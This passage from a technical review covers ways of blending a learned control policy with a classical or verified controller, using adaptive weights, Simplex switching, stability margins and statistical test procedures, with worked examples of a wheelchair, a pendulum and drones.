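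*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (Ikemoto, 2025) blends experts in proportions that it calculates instead of getting them from a trained network. The task is to swing a simulated pendulum upright without knowing its mass or friction. Each of the three experts is trained for a different combination of mass and friction. After each step, the program compares the pendulum's motion with the motion predicted by a simulation of each expert's pendulum. Every five steps, it shifts the blend towards the experts whose predictions best match the motion so far.

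The blend performed acceptably at all 380 tested combinations of mass and friction. A single policy trained on random combinations did poorly without the true mass and friction, and still failed at some combinations when given them. To handle sudden changes, Ikemoto made older prediction errors count less, and the blend's proportions then adjusted after the pendulum's mass jumped from 1.2 to 0.1 and later to 1.9.

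After the last jump, two experts with the same mass but different friction received nearly equal shares. The pendulum was almost still, so friction had no visible effect. A program that had to choose one expert might have switched back and forth between them, but the blend averaged their commands.

But good predictions don't guarantee good control. Ikemoto notes that the mathematical guarantee covers the prediction error and doesn't imply stability. Suppose the wheelchair has one expert for w = 0.25, with a gain of 3.6, and another for w = 1, with a gain of 1.2. If the true weight is 0.625, an equal mixture of the two predictions matches the motion exactly. But the average gain is 2.4 instead of the correct 1.68, so the wheelchair overshoots by 45% of its error, barely better than the fixed gain's worst case of 48%. Adding a third expert for w = 0.5 cuts the largest overshoot to 10%, provided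 the program blends only the two nearest experts.

### Adaptation compared with one fixed policy

*MAVEN* (2026) tested fixed and adaptive policies on a simulated quadrotor with one weakened rotor. A policy trained only on an undamaged quadrotor succeeded 69% of the time when the rotor lost 30% of its thrust and 11% when it lost 45%. A fixed policy trained on losses of up to 50% succeeded more than 96% of the time at losses of up to 45%, but only 31% beyond its training range. *MAVEN* attributes its adaptive policy's success to inferring the fault from recent flight. Training on a range of losses therefore provided most of the protection within that range, while adaptation mattered more beyond it.

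Adaptation can also do harm if the policy adapts to the wrong conditions. *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (2025) trained a legged robot's policy to use a learned description of the terrain and of the robot itself. On steep stairs, this policy succeeded in 1,892 of 2,000 trials with the right description, while a policy without any description succeeded in 1,580. When the first policy was given the description for walking down stairs instead of up, and a random description of the robot, it succeeded in only 1,323.

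*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) similarly found that, under some severe faults, a simulated humanoid did worse when it kept learning a correction during operation than when its original policy was frozen.

These failures all concern physical conditions. When Cramer et al. and Zuo et al. varied the blending weight, they always supplied its true value, so they did not measure how much a wrong value would worsen performance.

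A designer can limit that cost by making the policy more cautious when the estimate is uncertain. If the estimator reports that the wheelchair's weight is somewhere between a and b, the gain with the best worst case is

k = 0.4 + 1.6/(a + b)

and the largest share of the error left after one step is 0.8(b − a)/(a + b). An estimate between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a gain of 2.0 and leaves at most 16%. With no information beyond the full range of 0.25 to 1, the gain returns to the fixed policy's 1.68. This works only if the true weight is inside the reported range, so after a sudden handover the estimator has to widen the range before it has evidence for a new value.

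## Can the weight be chosen during operation to keep the system stable?

A program can adjust the weight to suit a fixed policy. The wheelchair policy with a gain of 3.6 is unstable alone but works perfectly at w = 0.25, so a program that always kept the weight there would prevent the instability. But finding that value required knowing both controllers' gains and having an exact model of the wheelchair, and designers of real machines seldom have this information. Their program has to set the weight from something it can measure while the machine runs, and a misleading measurement will lead to a bad weight.

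### Setting the weight from prediction errors

CORE-RL, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, blends a policy with a classical controller while the policy is still learning. The blended command is the value of u that minimises

(u − u_learned)² + λ(u − u_prior)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the blend with w = 1/(1 + λ). The second term penalises departures from the classical command. Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty a regulariser and use it to keep a flexible model close to a simpler one when data are scarce.

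A smaller w makes training more consistent but biases the result towards the classical controller. For example, with λ = 4, w is 0.2 and the variance that learning adds to the command falls by a factor of 25.

In the adaptive version, λ depends on the temporal-difference error. The critic predicts Q(s, a), the total future reward after command a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. One step later, the program compares this prediction with the reward r that it received plus the critic's next prediction:

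δ = r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. If the critic predicted 50, the reward was 1 and the next prediction is 45, then with γ = 0.99 the error δ is −4.45, so the first prediction now looks too high. The program then sets

λ = λ_max(1 − e^(−C|δ|))

where λ_max and C are constants that the designer tunes. With λ_max = 4 and C = 1, for example, w is 1 when δ is zero, 0.39 when |δ| is 0.5 and 0.22 when |δ| is 2. It never falls below 0.2, so the policy keeps a fifth of the command however bad the predictions are. The program also has to use the error from the previous step, because it can't calculate the current one until the machine has moved.

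The stability argument relies on the limit, described earlier, on how far the policy's command can differ from the classical one, and doesn't depend on the critic. Because of this limit, the policy acts as a bounded disturbance. Cheng and colleagues design the classical controller with H-infinity methods, which limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. Far enough from the target, the classical controller's corrective action is stronger than the disturbance from the policy and the unmodelled forces together, so a Lyapunov function decreases there. The machine therefore enters a region around the target and stays in it. The region is smaller if w is lower, the classical controller is more robust or the model is more accurate.

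In the earlier wheelchair example, where the two commands differ by at most 2 centimetres, the lasting error is at most 10w centimetres. But the adaptive rule allows w = 1 wherever the temporal-difference error is zero, so the guaranteed limit under that rule is 10 centimetres, the same as with no blending. The adaptive weight may well keep the wheelchair closer to its line in practice, but the guarantee comes from the limit on the difference and the partner's robustness.

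Cheng and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole, on car-following and on a racing simulator. For the pole, they designed the classical controller from a model whose mass and length were wrong by about 60%. For car-following, they used recordings of five cars on 8 miles of public road and controlled the fourth car's acceleration to save fuel. In both tasks, blending gave higher rewards and less variation between runs than the learning algorithm alone. The best fixed weights were low, about 0.2 for the pole and 0.17 for the car. With much higher weights in the car task, there was too little data to learn a good policy.

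The adaptive rule also did well on both tasks and gave the best policy in the racing simulator. Pretraining the policy on the classical controller did worse on the pole task, as did putting the penalty into the training objective instead of blending the commands. As the theory predicts, the pole stayed within a region that shrank as the classical controller's share grew.

None of these tests isolates the case where the critic is wrong but its temporal-difference error is small. This can happen because the error measures whether successive predictions agree with each other, and they can agree when all of them are wrong. Suppose a wheelchair earns a reward of 1 per step as it rolls across a landing towards a staircase, and the critic predicts 100 in every state. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0 at every step, so the policy has full control up to the edge. Repeated falls in training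 would correct this critic, so the danger is greatest in states that training seldom reached. Unpredictable rewards cause the opposite problem by keeping the error large and the policy's weight low even when the policy is good.

### A weight that can only fall

Li and colleagues proved that no fixed weight is safe with every stabilising policy, then proposed changing the weight during a single run. They blend a trained policy that cannot be modified with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Their system follows x' = Ax + Bu + f(x, u), where the designer knows A and B but not f, the part of the motion that the linear model misses. The LQR minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands if f is zero.

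The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set w to 1, so that the policy starts with full control.
2. At each step, calculate a candidate weight from the motion so far.
3. If the candidate is positive and the previous weight is larger than a fixed step size, set w to the candidate or to the previous weight minus the step size, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, set w to 0.
4. Execute the blend of the two commands and repeat.

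The weight stays unchanged only if the machine is exactly at its target, which rarely happens on a real machine. With a step size of 0.1, the partner therefore has full control after at most ten steps, unless the machine reaches the target exactly before then.

The stability theorem says that the error eventually shrinks exponentially, provided that

C_ℓ < (1 − ρ)/(C_F(1 + ‖K‖))

Here C_ℓ limits how fast f can change with the state and command, ρ is the rate at which errors shrink under the partner alone, C_F allows for temporary growth, and K is the partner's gain. For the wheelchair, ρ = 0.8, C_F = 1 and K = 0.4, so C_ℓ must be below about 0.14. The partner removes a fifth of the error at each step, and the unmodelled motion must be smaller than that. The policy's error can be any finite size, because the policy does not stay in control for long.

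However, the theorem allows the error to grow a great deal before that happens. If the wheelchair policy has a gain of 3.6 and the weight falls by 0.1 per step from 1, an error of 10 centimetres grows to about 142 centimetres in five steps, then shrinks to less than 1 centimetre in the next five. If the weight falls by only 0.01 per step, the error grows by a factor of about five billion before it starts to shrink. Both runs count as stable, but the wheelchair would hit a wall in either. A low candidate weight can cut the policy off much sooner, so in practice safety depends on how the program calculates that weight.

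Li and colleagues calculate the candidate much as one would fit the slope of a line, by comparing the policy's departures from the classical command with the corrections that, in hindsight, the observed modelling errors required. The candidate is about 1 if the two match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they are opposed, in which case the partner takes over. It is also 0 when the linear model predicts the motion perfectly, because no correction is needed. The formula assumes that the policy is an LQR with an added correction and uses approximations based on linear motion, but the theorems hold however the candidate is chosen.

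A second theorem limits the cost of the run compared with a controller that had advance knowledge of f. The limit on this ratio is the sum of three terms:

- a cost for relying on the classical controller, multiplied by 1 minus the final weight;
- a term for the policy's error ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches σ/(2‖H‖), a constant calculated from the known model and costs;
- a term for nonlinearity, proportional to C_ℓ and to the starting distance from the target.

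The policy's error ε is the largest difference between its command and the best one, divided by the distance from the target. The permitted error can be tiny. For example, the wheelchair partner's gain of 0.4 is the LQR solution if squared commands are penalised 50 times as heavily as squared errors, and ε must then be below 1/150. With no unmodelled motion, the policy's gain would have to lie between about 0.393 and 0.407. The cost theorem therefore covers only policies nearly identical to the partner in this example, and Li and colleagues had questioned the point of blending two similar controllers.

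### What the falling weight achieved in tests

Li and colleagues first tested the algorithm on balancing a pole, with an LQR designed for a cart and pole of twice the true mass. The learned policies balanced the pole at lower cost than the LQR when it started near upright, but the LQR did better from large angles. Two of the four learned policies became unstable at large angles, but the adaptive blend stabilised the pole there.

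The tested rule differs slightly from the one in the theorems. It omits the fixed step size and caps the learned step at 0.2 to stop the weight from falling too quickly. Each controller pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force of 10. When they pushed in opposite directions, the net force was (2w − 1) × 10 in the policy's direction, where w is the policy's weight. This force is zero at w = 0.5, so a gradual transfer of control can pass through a point where the cart receives no control force.

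The second test used records from a garage with electric vehicle chargers. Every five minutes, the program divided a limited power supply among five chargers. Its reward rose with the energy delivered and fell with unfinished charging and electricity costs. Li and colleagues trained a policy on data from May to August 2019. After people began working from home because of the COVID-19 pandemic, cars no longer arrived in a concentrated peak.

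| Test period | Average reward, policy alone | Average reward, adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 |
| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 |
| May–August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 |

Before the change, the blend earned 7% less than the policy, but it earned 10% more during the first months of the pandemic and 27% more in 2021. The initial loss is worth accepting if such shifts are likely. But Li and colleagues give no score for the LQR alone, so the gain in 2021 may come mostly from the LQR rather than from how the program chose the weight. The charging problem also breaks one of the theorems' assumptions, since new cars keep arriving even when every battery is full, so the result is encouraging but does not test the guarantee.

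The algorithm never raises the policy's weight after lowering it. If a wheelchair crosses a wet floor and the weight drops to zero, the partner stays in control when the wheelchair reaches dry floor, where the policy might be much better. A designer could reset the weight to 1 for each trip or each daily charge, but each reset also gives a bad policy another chance to cause a large error.

### Learning how much weight each state allows

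*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RL-AR, in which the learned policy begins with almost no weight and gains it state by state. The policy shares control with a model predictive controller. At every step, this controller uses an approximate model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, rejects plans that would break a safety limit, and executes the first command of the best remaining plan.

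A separate neural network sets w for each state. Designers pretrain it to output values near 0 everywhere. During learning, the program repeatedly samples stored states and adjusts the network to increase the critic's predicted return for the blended command. The policy's weight rises in familiar states as the policy improves there. Tian and colleagues prove that if the policy converges to a unique best policy, the best weight is 1, so the partner leaves no lasting bias.

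RL-AR was tested in simulation on two models of blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a pole on a cart. It had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any task. An ordinary learning algorithm failed in 19 to 99 of them on average, depending on the task, and a residual policy added to the same safe partner failed in 4 to 8. After training, RL-AR received far more reward than the safe partner alone. It nearly matched the ordinary algorithm on the pole task and did better on the other three.

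This method can also fail if the critic is overconfident, because the network raises w wherever the critic predicts a benefit. Tian and colleagues use two critics and take the lower prediction, and they point out that rarely visited states have little influence on the network's training. That keeps w low there if a table stores a separate value for each state. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so raising w in familiar states may also raise it in similar ones that the policy hasn't learned to handle.

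The failures they did find came from the partner, so a low weight on the policy is safe only if the partner is safe. They varied two properties of the simulated patient while leaving the partner's model unchanged. The method tolerated errors of more than 60%, but when both properties were far below the values in the model, the partner gave harmful doses. In the worst cases, all of the first 100 episodes failed.

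### Limiting the correction instead of the weight

A simpler safeguard, which needs no estimate of confidence, is to limit how far the policy can move the command. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) froze a large imitation-learned policy and trained a small residual policy to correct it, with each component of the correction limited to between −α and α. During training, the correction was added with a probability that rose gradually from 0 to 1.

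When given object positions, the combined policies achieved near-perfect success on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance. If the bound on the residual was too small, the residual couldn't correct enough, and if the bound was too large, learning was slow. But the useful range was fairly wide, with similar success for bounds from 0.1 to 0.5 in pushing a chair and from 0.03 to 0.1 in stacking cubes. Phasing in the residual too quickly could make training fail completely.

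These experiments measure learning, not recovery from disturbances, but the effect of a bound on stability is easy to calculate. If the wheelchair's partner removes a fifth of the error at each step and the correction can't exceed 1 centimetre, no policy can cause a lasting error of more than 5 centimetres. The bound also limits how much a good policy can help. With the weaker partner, which lets errors grow by a tenth at each step, a correction of 1 centimetre can't stop the drift once the error exceeds 10 centimetres. A small bound is therefore suitable only if the base controller can stabilise the machine by itself.

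### Weighting commands by their stated uncertainty

Some policies output a range of commands with a mean and a standard deviation, and a program can use the standard deviation as a measure of confidence. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, blended a frozen policy with a second network, called the prior, that represents a new goal. Their precision-weighted rule gives each mean a weight proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. In this report's notation, the frozen policy's weight is

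w = (α/σ_f²)/(α/σ_f² + (1 − α)/σ_p²)

where σ_f and σ_p are the standard deviations of the frozen policy and the prior, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If the standard deviations are equal, w is simply α. With α = 0.5, σ_f = 0.1 and σ_p = 1, the frozen policy gets 99% of the command.

Experiments with simulated running and hopping robots tested what happens when the prior is bad. The comparison method, additive mixing, averages the two outputs with equal weight, regardless of their uncertainty. The frozen policy alone had an average return of 1,410.5.

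| Prior | Prior alone | Additive mixing | Precision-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.3 | 164.2 | 1,499.8 |
| Trained, then damaged with noise | 193.8 | 362.0 | 639.6 |
| Undertrained | 200.4 | 753.3 | 1,110.0 |

Precision weighting almost completely neutralised the random prior, while additive mixing lost nearly nine tenths of the frozen policy's return. Hossain and colleagues explain that a degraded prior has low precision, so it gets little weight. This explanation fits the random prior better than the damaged one, because the precision-weighted blend lost more than half of the frozen policy's return with the damaged prior. A likely reason is that the damaged network still output fairly small uncertainties for commands that were now wrong.

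An overconfident prior can leave the frozen policy with too little of the command. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.05 and the frozen policy's is 0.1, then α = 0.5 gives the frozen policy only 20% of the command. Even at α = 0.9, the frozen policy's weight w is only 0.5 if the prior's stated standard deviation is a third of the frozen policy's.

This may partly explain a failure in another of their tests. On one walking task, the frozen policy alone had a return of 4,920, but the blend's return was between 62 and 399 at every value of α from 0.1 to 0.9. Blending at α = 0.9 also worsened the result on all nine combinations of robot and goal with training data that included expert behaviour. Hossain and colleagues conclude that such steering cannot improve a policy already near its best. They also describe a rule that sets α by limiting how far the blend's range of commands may move from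 the frozen policy's. The rule usually gave a value near the best one, but on that walking task none of the values they tried was safe.

### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture switches between two controllers without estimating the policy's competence. One is a high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, and the other is a high-assurance controller that engineers have verified. A decision module lets the policy take any action as long as the verified controller could still recover the machine afterwards. The module therefore needs the verified controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller is certain to bring the machine back to its target. It also has to exclude states from which the recovery would pass through a forbidden state.

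Suppose the wheelchair is in a corridor with walls 50 centimetres either side of its line. The partner shrinks every error, so it can recover from anywhere between the walls. The policy with a gain of 3.6 increases an initial error of 10 centimetres to 24. Its next command would increase the error to 58 centimetres, beyond the wall, so the module gives control to the partner, which reduces the error to 19. From there, the policy's next command would increase the error to 46 centimetres, still within the walls, so the module allows it.

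This continues indefinitely, with the error varying between about 17 and 50 centimetres. The module keeps the wheelchair from touching a wall, but it doesn't make the loop stable, because it keeps returning control to a policy that increases the error. In this example, Li and colleagues' algorithm settles the wheelchair on its line but may first drive it through the wall.

The difficult part is computing the region. If it contains a state from which the verified controller can't recover, the guarantee is false. If it leaves out many recoverable states, the module takes control from the policy too early. Jäger and colleagues describe a way to do most of the computation in advance and a small part at run time. Their example is a two-wheeled delivery robot that follows a path, with errors measured in sideways distance and heading.

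The first stage finds a core region around the path by contraction analysis, which checks whether any two nearby trajectories under the verified controller approach each other. The second stage extends this core by dividing the surrounding states into small sets and calculating where the robot could go from each one. If every possible trajectory from a set reaches the core safely, this stage adds the set to the region.

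These calculations normally enclose the possible positions in simple shapes, and the excess area grows with each step. Jäger and colleagues reduce this excess with Taylor models, which approximate the curved shape of the set of positions with a polynomial and add a margin for the remaining error. They also divide the operating conditions into ranges and compute regions separately for each range. During operation, the decision module combines the stored results that apply to the current conditions, so a robot in easy conditions isn't restricted by limits calculated for the hardest ones.

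The module can also choose among several verified controllers, for example to recover sooner. Its calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control step. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and on a physical robot it protected an imitation-learned policy. The guarantee still depends on the model, the range of conditions the engineers covered, and accurate measurements of the robot's position.

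### Blending compared with switching

Blending avoids the abrupt command changes that switching can cause. A program can lower the weight w smoothly as the machine approaches danger, whereas a safety filter that reacts to small fluctuations near a boundary may repeatedly turn on and off, which wears out motors. But a weight that depends on the state can create resting points that neither controller has on its own.

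Suppose the policy drives a wheelchair towards an obstacle at 0.5 metres per second and the partner backs away from it at the same speed. The policy's weight, w, falls steadily from 1 at a distance of 2 metres to 0 at 1 metre. The wheelchair's forward speed in metres per second is then w − 0.5, so it stops 1.5 metres from the obstacle and stays there. If the obstacle is a half-open door that the wheelchair could have passed slowly, the blend prevents a collision but also keeps the wheelchair from finishing the trip. Switching doesn't solve this, because if the partner takes over at 1 metre and returns control at 2, the wheelchair drives back and forth between those distances. A partner that can steer through or around the obstacle would solve both problems.

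An unintended resting point can appear even if both controllers aim for the same target. Each controller stabilises the two-motor platform from earlier on its own. Suppose w falls linearly from 1 at the target to 0 at a distance of 1 metre. At 6.7 centimetres from the target, w is 0.933 and the blend has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If the errors in the two directions are about 6.5 and 1.7 centimetres, they stay the same at the next step, so the platform doesn't move. A slightly larger error in the same proportions grows, and checking each controller separately would not reveal either problem.

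An advantage of switching is that each controller operates only at the weight it was prepared for. A policy trained alone always acts at w = 1, and engineers verify the partner at w = 0, whereas a state-dependent blend exposes the policy to every weight in between. Switching still needs a minimum dwell time because rapid alternation can cause instability, but engineers can calculate that time in advance for a known controller.

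Switching therefore seems to me the better basis for a guarantee when a machine has a verified controller and a known recovery region. Designers can still use blending to smooth the commands well inside that region. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a person sharing control with a copilot, because nobody can compute the states from which that person is certain to recover. Simplex could still protect the pair if a third, verified controller could take over from both.

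## How far can the weight move before control fails, and how is this tested?

In the simplest case, the partner is inactive, as when a person has let go of the joystick. The machine then executes w·u_learned, so changing the weight only strengthens or weakens the learned command. The loop's tolerance of this scaling is called its gain margin, the range of factors that can multiply the command without making the loop unstable.

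For the wheelchair, x' = 1.2x + u, and a policy that commands −kx gives m = 1.2 − wk. The loop is stable when wk is between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 1.2, which removes the whole error at w = 1, the loop is stable when w is above 1/6. At lower weights, the command is too weak to stop the drift.

A higher gain would keep the loop stable at lower weights, but k has to stay below 2.2 for stability at w = 1. At w = 1/11, k would have to be above 2.2, so no fixed gain stabilizes the loop both at w = 1 and at any weight of 1/11 or less. If the error doubled at each step instead of growing by a fifth, the limit would be 1/3 rather than 1/11.

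A weight-conditioned policy can avoid this limit by using a gain of 1.2/w, but only until its commands reach the machine's maximum. With the earlier maximum of 20 centimetres per step and w = 0.05, the policy can no longer overcome the drift once the error exceeds 5 centimetres.

At w = 0 no training can help, because the wheelchair is unstable by itself and the policy's command doesn't reach it. An error of 10 centimetres takes nine steps to grow past 50 centimetres, so the policy might still recover from a brief loss of control.

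If the partner is active, the blend equals the partner's command plus w times the difference between the two commands. The same calculation then applies to that difference, with the machine and its partner treated as one machine.

### What classical theory guarantees

Some controllers have a guaranteed gain margin. One is the LQR, the type of controller that Li and colleagues used as the partner. In continuous time, where the controller updates its command at every instant, an LQR stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace this to an inequality that Kalman proved. The same inequality gives a phase margin of 60 degrees, so the command can lag by up to a sixth of an oscillation without making the system unstable.

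The factor of one half is easy to derive for a single quantity. If the error grows at a rate a without control, a command of −kx stabilises it whenever k is greater than a. The LQR gain is

k = a + √(a² + q/r)

where q is the penalty on squared errors and r the penalty on squared commands. This is always more than 2a, so half of it is still enough.

The guarantee also covers a weight that changes during operation, because the LQR's predicted future cost falls at every factor above one half and is therefore a common Lyapunov function for all of them. In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, Safonov and Athans (1977) proved robustness to a broad class of such changes in machines with several inputs.

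With an inactive partner, an LQR designed for w = 0.5 would therefore be stable at every weight from 0.25 to 1. In the earlier wheelchair examples, by contrast, training at a low weight was dangerous because a higher gain made the wheelchair overshoot and become unstable. A higher gain doesn't cause this overshoot in continuous time.

The guarantee assumes that the linear model is correct, that the controller measures the whole state without error, and that commands have no delay or size limit. A digital controller holds each command until the next step, which alone weakens the guarantee. Bu and colleagues prove that the set of stabilising gains is bounded for machines with one input in discrete time, so the margin can't be infinite.

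The lower limit can also rise above one half. If commands are penalised heavily enough, the wheelchair's LQR gain is close to 0.37. Halving that gain gives m = 1.017, so the wheelchair slowly drifts away. In Shaked (1986), *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, the discrete-time margins depend on each system's matrices.

### When the state has to be estimated

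Most machines don't measure their whole state. A linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates it from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and applies the LQR gain to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one measurement and one input. It uses f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the penalty on errors, and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the random disturbance. Multiplying the command by more than 1 + 1/(df) makes the loop unstable, and this limit approaches 1 as q and σ grow. When q = σ = 60, f and d are both 10, and the loop is stable only for factors between about 0.93 and 1.01. A controller designed for w = 1 would then fail if the weight dropped to 0.92. The filter causes this fragility because it predicts the machine's motion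 as if the command had its full effect.

Reinforcement learning can find equally fragile controllers. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) trained a small linear policy on a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. The policy's cost was 8.3% above the optimum, but it was stable only for factors between 0.9633 and 1.0109.

Over 25 training runs on a simplified flexible aircraft, the policies' cost varied only between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but the change in gain they were guaranteed to tolerate without losing stability varied from about ±1% to about ±30%. Average reward was therefore a poor predictor of how far the weight could move.

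More data can reduce a learned controller's cost, but fragile problems may require a lot of data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on how far a learned controller's cost exceeds the optimum. The bound depends on how sensitive the best controller is to the machine's unknown properties, and on how precisely the data determine those properties. It holds for any algorithm that turns recorded data into a stabilising linear controller, so giving the algorithm a history of past measurements doesn't avoid it. Variants of Doyle's example are among the hard cases.

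The classical guarantees do not automatically apply to a neural policy. The LQR's margin follows from the exact formula for its gain, whereas a network trained on reward learns only an approximation of good behaviour in the states it has visited. The network's effective gain also varies from state to state, and its observations are often incomplete.

### Training for a margin

Venkataraman and Seiler widened the margin by multiplying the command by a random factor during training. For example, factors between 0.6 and 1.4 are equivalent to varying the weight by up to 40% when the partner is inactive. Larger variations gave wider margins but worse control performance. Using stronger random disturbances instead narrows the margin in Doyle's example, because they push the machine around without changing how it responds to commands.

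Random variation does not prove that a particular range is safe. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) enforces a required stability margin during training. After each reinforcement learning step, the program searches for a Lyapunov function that proves the margin. If it can't find one, it moves the network's parameters to a nearby setting for which the proof succeeds.

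A disk margin measures how much a command's strength and timing can change together before the loop may become unstable. Testing both together matters because a loop with large gain and phase margins can still be unstable under a tiny combined change. In its symmetric form, a disk margin of size α covers every gain factor from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α). With α = 2/3, the range is 0.5 to 2. A policy trained at a weight of w = 0.5 with an inactive partner could then be certified for weights between 0.25 and 1, even if the weight changes during operation.

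The certificate requires a model of the machine that is linear or whose nonlinear parts stay within known mathematical limits. It is conservative, so a policy without one may still be stable. Aviation regulators already state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins, so such certificates could be useful for approving neural controllers.

### An unstable band between stable weights

The stable weights don't always form a single range. The earlier platform is stable at w = 0 and w = 1 but unstable at most weights in between, and much narrower unstable bands are also possible.

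Bu and colleagues give an example with three quantities and one input that has stable gains on both sides of a single gain where the machine is only marginally stable. A small change turns that point into a band. If one coefficient rises from 0.1304 to 0.1314 and the partner is inactive, the loop's characteristic polynomial is

λ³ + (0.825 + w)λ² + (1.21 + 7.5w)λ + (0.1314 + 12.5w)

The test for cubics used earlier shows that the loop is unstable for weights between about 0.329 and 0.352. The loop is stable at both ends of the weight's full range and at every multiple of 0.1, so a sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss the instability.

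Even inside the band, a short test could miss the instability. If time is in seconds, an oscillation at w = 0.34 takes about two hours to double. Recovery times on either side of the band would give a clearer warning, but a test that recorded only whether each run crashed would miss it. At w = 0 and w = 1, a disturbance halves in about 5 or 6 seconds, but this takes about ten minutes at w = 0.3 and about five minutes at w = 0.4.

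With a linear model, an engineer can calculate the unstable bands directly, and Bu and colleagues provide an algorithm for machines with one input and one measured output. For a neural policy, the calculation applies only close to the target, where the network is roughly linear. Elsewhere, the engineer has to rely on a certificate or tests.

### A test procedure

Before testing, the team should define the forbidden states and decide how close to its target the machine must return, and how soon, to count as recovered. The tests should use the complete system, including command limits, delays and any safety filter. The team can try dangerous cases in a simulator first, then choose a smaller set for the real machine.

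1. **Sweep the weight.** Hold w constant at values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and start each run with a disturbance. Use smaller steps wherever recovery is slow.
2. **Test the end points for longer.** Set w to 0 and to 1, as a fault or a takeover might, and keep it there. If the machine is unstable at w = 0, measure how long it takes to reach a forbidden state.
3. **Change the weight during the run.** Apply sudden steps in both directions, ramps of different lengths, and repeated switching at intervals from one control step up to the normal recovery time. Some loops are stable at every fixed weight but unstable when the weight alternates.
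4. **Change the partner.** Include partners absent from training, such as one that does nothing, one that reacts late and one that steers the other way. Tests with people are also necessary, since copilots that worked with one simulated pilot sometimes failed with another.
5. **Combine changes.** Repeat the most difficult weight tests with different loads, friction, wind and delay.

The last step can reveal failures that separate tests miss. The wheelchair with k = 1.2, an inactive partner and w = 0.28 is an example. If the motors lose a fifth of their strength, the loop is stable down to w = 0.21. If drift multiplies the error by 1.3 instead of 1.2, it is stable down to w = 0.25. With both changes, it is stable only above w = 0.31, so at w = 0.28 the wheelchair passes each separate test but fails the combined one.

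For every run, the team should record any forbidden state the system enters, the largest error and the recovery time, as well as the reward. Average reward alone can hide failures, as it did in Xu and Tran's pendulum simulations.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

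The runs have to be independent, so 300 consecutive seconds of one drive don't count as 300 runs. The team also has to freeze the policy before the runs begin. If they retrain it after a failure, they need new runs to calculate a new bound.

The bound applies only to the distribution of conditions in the test. Suppose each run uses a random weight, and the policy always fails in a band covering a thousandth of the range. There is a 74% chance that 300 runs will all miss the band. The bound of 1% would be correct for random weights, but a machine that normally operates inside the band would fail every time.

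Choi and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for BRACE, using 2,500 simulated flights for each wind condition. In Corridor, narrowing the range of wind forces to 0.2–0.4 times the drone's weight raised its success rate from 65.6% to 100.0% (to the nearest tenth), with a 95% lower bound of 99.8%. That bound doesn't apply to the original range of winds, and anyone who relied on it there would greatly overestimate the chance of success.

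A bound also applies only to the policy tested, so each newly trained policy needs its own test, even if the training method is the same. For the narrower range of winds, five policies trained with one method had lower bounds from 78.5% to 99.8%.

Bounding the failure rate separately for several conditions takes more runs. With 20 conditions, a team needs about 600 runs without a failure in each condition to be 95% confident that all 20 failure rates are below 1%. This is feasible in simulation but rarely on hardware. On a real drone in opposing winds, BRACE succeeded in 16 of 20 flights and a version without the wind estimate succeeded in 11 of 20. The 95% intervals were 56.3–94.3% and 31.5–76.9%, so the difference could be due to chance.

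When the partner is a person, the number of people tested also matters. If ten people each make 30 trips without a failure, the 300 trips don't establish a 1% upper bound on the failure rate for new users, because trips by the same person are not independent. If the ten were a random sample of users, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would have a failure in 30 trips is 26%.
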